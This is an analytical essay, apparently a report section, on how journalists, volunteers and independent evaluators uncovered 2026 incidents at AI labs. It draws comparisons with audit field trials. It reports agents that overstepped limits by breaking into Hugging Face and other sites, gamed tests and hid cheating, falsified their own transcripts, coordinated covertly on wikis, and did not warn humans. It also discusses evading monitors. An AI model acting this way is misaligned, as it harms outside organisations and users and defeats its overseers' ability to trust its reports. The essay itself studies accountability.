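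The researchers made all these changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat measurements, because auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. Some false reporting continued under the new system.

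The factories also began to pollute less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28 percent reduction. Almost all of it came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The likely reason is that the regulator punished only extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases. When the pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. The factories that cleaned up were the ones most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly.

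Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who check their work, so a permanent system would need someone to watch for collusion.

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in every industry face this conflict of interest, and in every market they knew of, the client hired the auditor directly. They cite a study comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business to lose. After Enron, three former heads of the SEC asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress decided against it.

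### Roads, factories and AI labs

Olken's trial is good evidence that audits can deter misconduct in ways that a count of exposed cases would miss. But it did not test what happens without audits, because every village already had some chance of being audited. It also tested a weak form of public scrutiny, in which villagers could attend a meeting and fill in a form, whereas reporters, researchers and competitors watch AI labs full time.

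Lab employees also know much more about their work than most villagers knew about road building, but that knowledge helps only with the first step in the detection chain. The villagers seem to have known about the missing gravel and still did little, because complaining was risky and the benefits went to everyone. An engineer who knows that a lab skipped its biology test is in a similar position, since the engineer alone might lose a job for reporting it, while millions of people would benefit from a safer model.

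Some people have a personal reason to complain about AI labs, as the workers did about their wages. Customers will notice if a lab overcharges them, and authors may sue if it copies their books. A rival may publish a test that makes a competitor's model look bad. Public scrutiny is probably most reliable for problems like these. It is likely to be less reliable for a skipped safety test, unless a journalist can build a career on the story or the law rewards the person who reports it.

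Audits of AI labs may also be less effective than audits of roads or factories, because AI auditors have no settled standards comparable to Gujarat's pollution limits. Labs might respond as the villages may have done, by keeping the audited records in order and cutting corners elsewhere, for instance on a danger their framework doesn't mention.

The Gujarat trial is most relevant to how labs choose their evaluators. A lab usually decides which evaluators to invite and how much access to give them. Even an unpaid evaluator may not be invited back after publishing an embarrassing result. The trial suggests that favourable reports from evaluators who depend on the lab for future invitations deserve suspicion, but also that the same evaluators might report honestly under different rules. A second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, if the lab kept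 the same version of the model available.

Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder. More than 30 audit firms took part in the Gujarat trial each year, and each factory visit took about a day. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and an auditor might need months to understand one lab. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors keep the same client for more than a year when they need a long time to learn about it. That would save time, but it would also give the lab and its auditor longer to become comfortable with each other.

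Honest reports would still not be enough to change what labs do. If nobody can penalise an AI lab for a poor audit result, or the public never hears about it, the lab may ignore the report, as the factories slightly over Gujarat's limits seem to have done.

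## What have outsiders found at AI labs without inside access?

Most of what outsiders have found at AI labs dates from a few months in 2026, and most of it concerns agents made by OpenAI. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own. OpenAI was training and testing these agents internally, but some reached other people's websites and computers. The owners, and volunteers who went looking, could then see what the agents had left behind.

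### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's network over a weekend. Hugging Face's own monitoring software had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company shut the intruders out and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

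Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's announcement stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion by the time the companies made contact. A reader might have concluded that both noticed at about the same time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the dates that the first announcement left out. Together with Hugging Face's statement, they produce this sequence:

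| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's network |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs happen to erase the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
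| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face caught the break-in itself, and OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour three days after Hugging Face had gone public. People familiar with the investigation gave reporters a consistent account, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI's alert came from its own monitoring, so it might have discovered the agents without help, but too late to protect Hugging Face.

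Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders but could not tell who was responsible. As with Volkswagen's diesel cars, outsiders could measure the effect but needed someone inside the company to explain it.

The outsiders also influenced how much OpenAI explained. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A few days later Hugging Face published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI's own update that day consisted of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026), and its full technical report came four weeks later. Hugging Face could publish so much because it had its own records and did not need OpenAI's permission to use them.

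Other labs may have started checking their records too. Sibenco reports that on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The timing suggests that the publicity prompted the disclosure, though Anthropic may already have been investigating.

It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have told the public about the break-in if Hugging Face had kept quiet. OpenAI says it followed the usual procedure for a security breach, but by the time it made the connection, Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the press. OpenAI handled another incident quite differently when nobody outside the company had recognised it.

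### A wiki in Germany

After the attack on Hugging Face, four researchers began searching the internet for traces of other agents. They included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to suggest kinds of websites that agents might be able to write on. Its suggestions included old wikis, which are sites that visitors can edit.

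In late August the researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. The agents had used it as a message board to share answers to timed tests and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. They started on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

A moderator of the wiki had noticed the messages on 2 June, almost three months before the researchers did, and begun deleting them as spam, but did not connect them with an AI lab. The researchers made the connection because they were looking for agents and knew what the ones at Hugging Face had done.

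Their evidence that these agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half of the agents had given themselves names suggesting the company, such as "OAIResearchMar26", and much of the activity came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. But anyone can invent a username or rent a Microsoft server. The researchers also found that people linked to OpenAI had visited the wiki, and that the agents had stopped abruptly after such visits (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). This timing would be a strange coincidence if the agents belonged to someone else.

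The researchers shared their findings with Reuters before publishing them on 4 September. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) combined the researchers' evidence with information from insiders. The researchers had established what the agents wrote and when, and had made a good case for whose agents they were, but they could not establish what OpenAI's managers had known. For that, Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

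Four people also told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to look into the wider pattern, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The visits to the wiki support the claim that OpenAI knew about the incident before the article was published. The claim about resistance rests entirely on the unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check it.

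OpenAI had some reasonable complaints about the story. Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication, so it could not respond to the details. It also objected to the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. DseWiki does invite the public to edit its pages, although its moderator plainly did not want thousands of messages from AI agents.

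The next day OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, mostly as a research question, and that it considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already published. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

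The lack of a standard was a real problem, but the rest of the explanation is less convincing. A general description in a research publication would not have told DseWiki's moderator who was filling the site with messages. According to Nolan, OpenAI also did not say when it learned of the incident.

Evidence of the incident had been on public websites since May, but no one outside OpenAI had traced it to the company. Willison doubts that OpenAI would have tried to cover the incident up, because the evidence was public. That is a fair point, but a company that knew no one had made the connection could reasonably have expected the evidence to stay unnoticed.

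### The search spreads

The researchers published their data as well as their conclusions, and other people began using it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to find other sites with the same odd names and phrases. By 10 September, Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belonged to, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

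Much of this was unconfirmed, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents. Satter and Seetharaman had firmer evidence in their 9 September report for Reuters. Six groups of independent investigators, and data reviewed by Reuters, pointed to more than 10 further sites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. The reporters described this as less serious than hacking and in some ways closer to spam.

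Researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that AI agents had used other people's access codes to take data from an FBI website (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The site publishes crime statistics, and the researchers explained that the agents had not hacked a private database.

Outsiders can usually check and extend each other's work more easily than an auditor's, because auditors generally keep their clients' records confidential. Anyone could check the wiki data, and within a week unpaid volunteers had extended the original discovery to many more sites. But they were searching for agents that wrote like the ones they already knew about, so agents that used different phrases, or that read websites without writing anything, would have been much harder to find.

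### The September disclosures

Later that month the public learned of several more serious incidents, and outsiders had a smaller part in finding them.

An OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Australian health spending. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 July (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026), but Coker (*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026) places it in June. Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing its agents' activity and emailed a department's generic address on 10 September to tell the government, almost eight weeks after the breach if Albanese's date is right.

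Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach two days later and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long. The agent had seen no personal information, and the government described the data as not particularly sensitive. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the research organisation Transluce also says it uncovered details of the breach.

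Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, whereas the Australian government missed one for weeks. One likely reason is that the agents at Hugging Face took control of many servers and left thousands of records, while the Australian breach was much smaller. Relying on victims to report intrusions that are hard to notice would be unwise.

On 25 September Reuters was the first to report that OpenAI's agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had found 53 such images. The images came from users who had not opted out of letting the company train models on their data. OpenAI would not disclose whether they showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

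A news agency broke this story, but outsiders probably did not discover the problem. The agents had posted the images under links that were not publicly listed, and a stranger who came across an image would not have known that it came from OpenAI's training data. A person briefed on the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. As in the fraud count by Dyck and colleagues, the press may be getting credit for an insider's tip.

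That day, the *New York Times* published a different kind of discovery by Parse, a start-up with no reported privileged access to OpenAI. Parse had found that OpenAI's agents created nearly a million shortened web links in July (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*). The links contained encoded information.

Also on 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of third parties about incidents involving its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked, and blamed the enormous volume of agent records it had to search. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the agents had also read data from the US Census Bureau and reposted data from the SEC. OpenAI expected its review to take months.

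These incidents came to light during an investigation that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders therefore deserve some credit even for problems they did not find, since their discoveries gave OpenAI a strong reason to search its own records. But they had found only a small part of the problems. By late September, investigators were looking into "tens of thousands" of AI security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026), although many may have been trivial.

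### Reading what labs publish

Journalists, campaigners and politicians can also compare a lab's documents. This takes more patience than technical skill and works best when the lab has published a specific promise.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) compared the new version with OpenAI's earlier position. OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but now it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Experts disagreed about the change, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it. The comparison showed that OpenAI had weakened a promise, but not whether the company had been keeping the old one.

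A careful reader can sometimes tell that a lab has left something out. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI how many times its models had accessed the internet without permission. According to his office, the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them. Agents were filling the German wiki during those months. Casar could not tell from the letter alone what OpenAI had left out.

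Campaigners have used OpenAI's publications against it in a similar way. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company, wrote a footnoted account of the Hugging Face incident. It pointed out that OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and realised this only after Hugging Face's announcement. Readers can check the footnotes, unlike the claims of an anonymous source. But the campaigners could draw only on what OpenAI and others had chosen to publish.

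This kind of scrutiny can punish a lab for being candid. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, meaning that it was harder to spot misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Within a week, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had sent Altman a letter that quoted the disclosure and asked why OpenAI had released the model anyway. The question was sensible, but Blumenthal could ask it only because OpenAI had published an unflattering result. A lab that wanted to avoid such letters could publish less, just as Meta, according to two of its former researchers, suppressed research after Frances Haugen's leak.

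### Testing released models

Outsiders can also test the models in two main ways. One is to send questions to a model running on the company's computers, as most people do. The company can block a question, change the model without warning or close the account. The other is to use an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with powerful enough computers can download it and run it privately. Researchers can then repeat a test on exactly the same model, remove its safeguards to see what it does without them, or study its internal workings.

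While investigating the break-in, Hugging Face staff first gave the intruders' commands to leading models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

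Hugging Face discovered a fault in the providers' safeguards through ordinary use, not deliberate testing, and reported it to them. This single case does not show how often the filters obstruct people who are defending themselves. But it suggests that researchers studying whether a hosted model could help an attacker will learn something about the filters and very little about the underlying model if their questions are blocked. Unless the weights are public, outsiders can therefore rarely produce the pre-safeguard results that Bowen and colleagues wanted from labs.

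Neither form of access would have helped outsiders examine the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had built it for internal research and never planned to release it. After the incident the company deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access to it.

### What left no trace outside

The earliest warnings about OpenAI's agents were all inside the company. The agents used the message board on OpenAI's network for two months before they broke into Hugging Face, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Casar's office points out that OpenAI's security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let its tests continue both times. Outsiders could not have found any of this by searching the internet, and they learned it mainly because OpenAI published it after the break-in.

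OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It later estimated that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The decision to leave the monitors off was internal, and outsiders had no way to notice it until the agents had broken into another company.

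People who wanted to understand such decisions had to ask OpenAI for its records. In August a group of state attorneys general requested all of OpenAI's materials on earlier intrusions by its models (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), but journalists and volunteers had no such access.

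A skipped biology test would be even harder for outsiders to discover. The agents were detectable because they wrote on other people's websites and broke into other people's servers, but an executive's decision to approve a release without the promised test would leave no such evidence outside the lab.

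## What have outside evaluators found when AI labs let them in?

A few outsiders have seen internal records that reporters and volunteers could only request. Their access has ranged from days inside a lab to a single document. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a standard that is useful for comparing these reviews. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of labs' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of the labs' systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, auditors must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

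The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Properties of that system, if the company's information is sound |
| AAL-2 | Get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at the company as a whole | Risks across the company |
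| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and cover all relevant systems, processes and risks | Risks across the company, with greater confidence |
| AAL-4 | Check enough to withstand deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived them about anything significant |

An auditor at AAL-1 might accept a lab's statement that it had assessed biological risk. An auditor at AAL-2 should ask to see the test results, and one at AAL-4 should be able to tell if the lab had fabricated them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and want the leading labs to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet audit a lab at the top two levels, for technical and organisational reasons.

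The proposal argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Most outside assessments use only public information and released products. When a lab shares more, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in expanding such work. But their description of current practice fits what happened at OpenAI later that year.

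### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate, eight days after it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, who joined under contract to METR.

They agreed to answer seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. It also set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

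The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 200 more when the investigators asked. It handed over the full contents of the agents' message board late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how much was missing.

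OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August, and they used the second visit to measure how much they had missed. They sampled 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only 3 of the 15 to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

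For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. It found them with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their records. They concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity that week.

PwC tested the controls that Facebook had listed, but this could not show whether the list was complete. At OpenAI, the investigators tested whether the company had given them everything, found that it hadn't, and got most of what was missing. However, their test could not detect an agent that joined the attack without ever using the main board.

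The extra records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that the group's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended on schedule, even honest investigators would have written a much less accurate report.

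### What the records revealed

METR published the results on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased OpenAI model ran about 95 percent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. Hugging Face had recorded the intruders' actions but could not have known how many agents were behind them or what each was trying to do.

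The investigators also corrected OpenAI's initial public statement that its agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in case OpenAI's scoring program could detect that they had not solved the tasks in the permitted way. As far as the investigators could tell, the program did not check for this, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

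Many agents had no permitted way to succeed. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the required method. Agents were told to use only that method and that they would fail if they used another. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, did not include these instructions. Without the investigators' summary, readers could not have known whether OpenAI had asked its agents to behave this way.

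Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those the investigators reviewed. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful falsifications. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had also gained control of the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely, but possible, that agents had altered the messages in any important way. Auditors of AI labs may therefore have to consider whether models, as well as managers, have tampered with the evidence.

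The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They found three to six that briefly considered it and none that did, so OpenAI could not have relied on its agents to report one another.

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's management, including the warnings it had missed since late May, came from the company's own report. OpenAI admitted there that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. According to Forlini, the report also revealed that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data, before it knew that the intruders were its own agents.

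OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. But the investigators' scope excluded events before 26 June, OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. They had access to people who might have known why nobody acted on the warnings, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

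### Who set the terms

METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. This access gave METR no profit, but it made the investigators depend on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They reported that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

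OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting anyone in. They wrote that this pressure had affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but that they stood by their conclusions. METR risks losing access if it reports honestly, much as the factory auditors in Gujarat risked losing a fee.

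OpenAI decided in advance which questions the investigators would answer. This is a bigger problem than any suppression of their findings, and there is no sign that it suppressed an important one. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that the company responsible for the incident had chosen the investigators, controlled what they saw and would decide what to do about the results. They accepted that a narrow scope might be justified, but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to set it. Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders voluntarily.

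Jackson and Ford also objected that the investigators had given most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators had used the model because many transcripts ran to millions of words, far more than three people could read in six days.

The investigators themselves described the problems with using copies of the model for analysis. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when making a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The copies wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. The investigators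 did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

Hugging Face had analysed the same attack with an open-weight model on its own servers. The investigators might have reduced the risk of a biased analysis by running such a model at OpenAI and comparing the results, though a less capable model might have made more mistakes. They had only six days, so they could not have completed the work without AI.

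The investigators studied only the attack on Hugging Face, so they did not cover the activity on the German wiki, most of which took place before 26 June. The public learned about the wiki from volunteers and Reuters nine days after the investigators published. If Reuters' sources were right that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, some of those officials may have known during the investigation.

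Even so, the investigation produced facts that nobody else could have. Hugging Face had records of what the agents did on its servers, and the volunteers had the messages that agents left on public websites, but neither had the agents' private reasoning, which showed why the agents attacked and how they tried to hide their cheating. The critics were right that a compulsory inquiry with a wider scope would have been better. But nobody had ordered one to start that July, and without METR and Redwood the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what happened inside its network.

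### What a full investigation would need

METR had set out what it would want for such an investigation shortly before it went into OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which asks for much more than OpenAI gave:

| Access METR wants | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had shut down the main model |
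| Read complete transcripts, or reconstruct the incident | A little over 90 percent of activity on the main board, for about a week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data to find the cause | Out of scope |

The last item would take the most work, and METR suggests it only for especially thorough investigations. Because a full inquiry could take weeks or months, METR also sees a place for quick, narrow ones that give the public the basic facts. The OpenAI investigation did this fairly well, but it could not establish why the models had learned to behave as they did or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. A customer or regulator would need to know both before trusting the next model.

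### Results from other labs

Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate security incidents in which its model Claude gained access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic says it told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access, but mistakenly connected it to the real internet. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so we can compare only the agreement's terms with OpenAI's, and Anthropic's are more generous.

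METR has also examined one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes to argue that the danger from its models is low. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May, using some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. This does not mean the risk was high, but it does mean that the report is not enough to show the risk was very low.

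METR's tests of a new model, Claude Mythos 5, were much narrower. Before the model's release in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, so METR relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate major research projects lasting several weeks. The tests were a useful measure of the model's abilities, but they could not have shown whether Anthropic was following its safety framework.

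In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a later report, from August, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version and could not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it allowed publication without redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. If Anthropic had blocked the review, readers might never have heard of it, so we can infer little from its publication about what would happen to a harsher one.

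Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also set conditions for evaluators' independence, including that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

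The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who read only the public report would have had trouble reaching this conclusion, because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed.

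*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

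The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, so this is not evidence of a lie. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. Finding such omissions is one of the main reasons to let auditors compare public claims with private records. An employee could have noticed this one too, but few people would risk their job to report a misleading phrase.

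The public could not check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

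Financial auditors keep their clients' records confidential too, so secrecy alone does not make an audit worthless. But other experts can check a financial auditor's work against settled standards. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI auditors in a similar way and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. Until one exists, readers of METR's conclusions about Anthropic have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to play down the risk.

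Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The Decoder says the report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, with some escaping from test environments or trying to hide what they had done. METR (2026) says it drew the incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies and its own tests.

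OpenAI took part in the Frontier Risk Report, which came out about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Outside evaluators had given OpenAI and the public a general warning that agents could behave this way, but OpenAI still ran its hacking tests without the monitors that might have caught the agents. Such findings do little good unless someone has to respond to them.

### Has anyone audited an AI lab?

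The investigation at OpenAI was an outside evaluation of an incident, not a formal audit. The investigators were independent and had non-public records, but they studied the agents' behaviour and did not judge OpenAI against a standard or check its claims. The tests of Mythos 5 were an outside evaluation of a model. The Frontier Risk Report was closer to an audit because it looked at how labs used AI internally, but METR designed it as a pilot to assess a type of risk, not to test whether each lab kept its promises.

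METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a formal audit. In each, METR independently examined a claim by Anthropic and stated whether it agreed. The October review barely qualifies, since the reviewers saw only Anthropic's own document and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. The November review qualifies more clearly because METR could compare the claim with a large amount of private data. We can call it a formal audit of one claim, but it did not audit Anthropic as a whole or give the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires.

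In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues in a personal capacity that even talk of auditing is premature. She says companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Labs report results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

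Her objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe. Financial auditors can check a bank balance against the bank's records, but auditors have no similar record of a model's intentions. Her objection is weaker against an auditor who checks whether a lab did what it said. Someone with access to the test records could find out whether the lab ran the promised biology test before the release, without settling how dangerous the model is. An auditor could also have asked why OpenAI's staff did not act on what they saw in late May.

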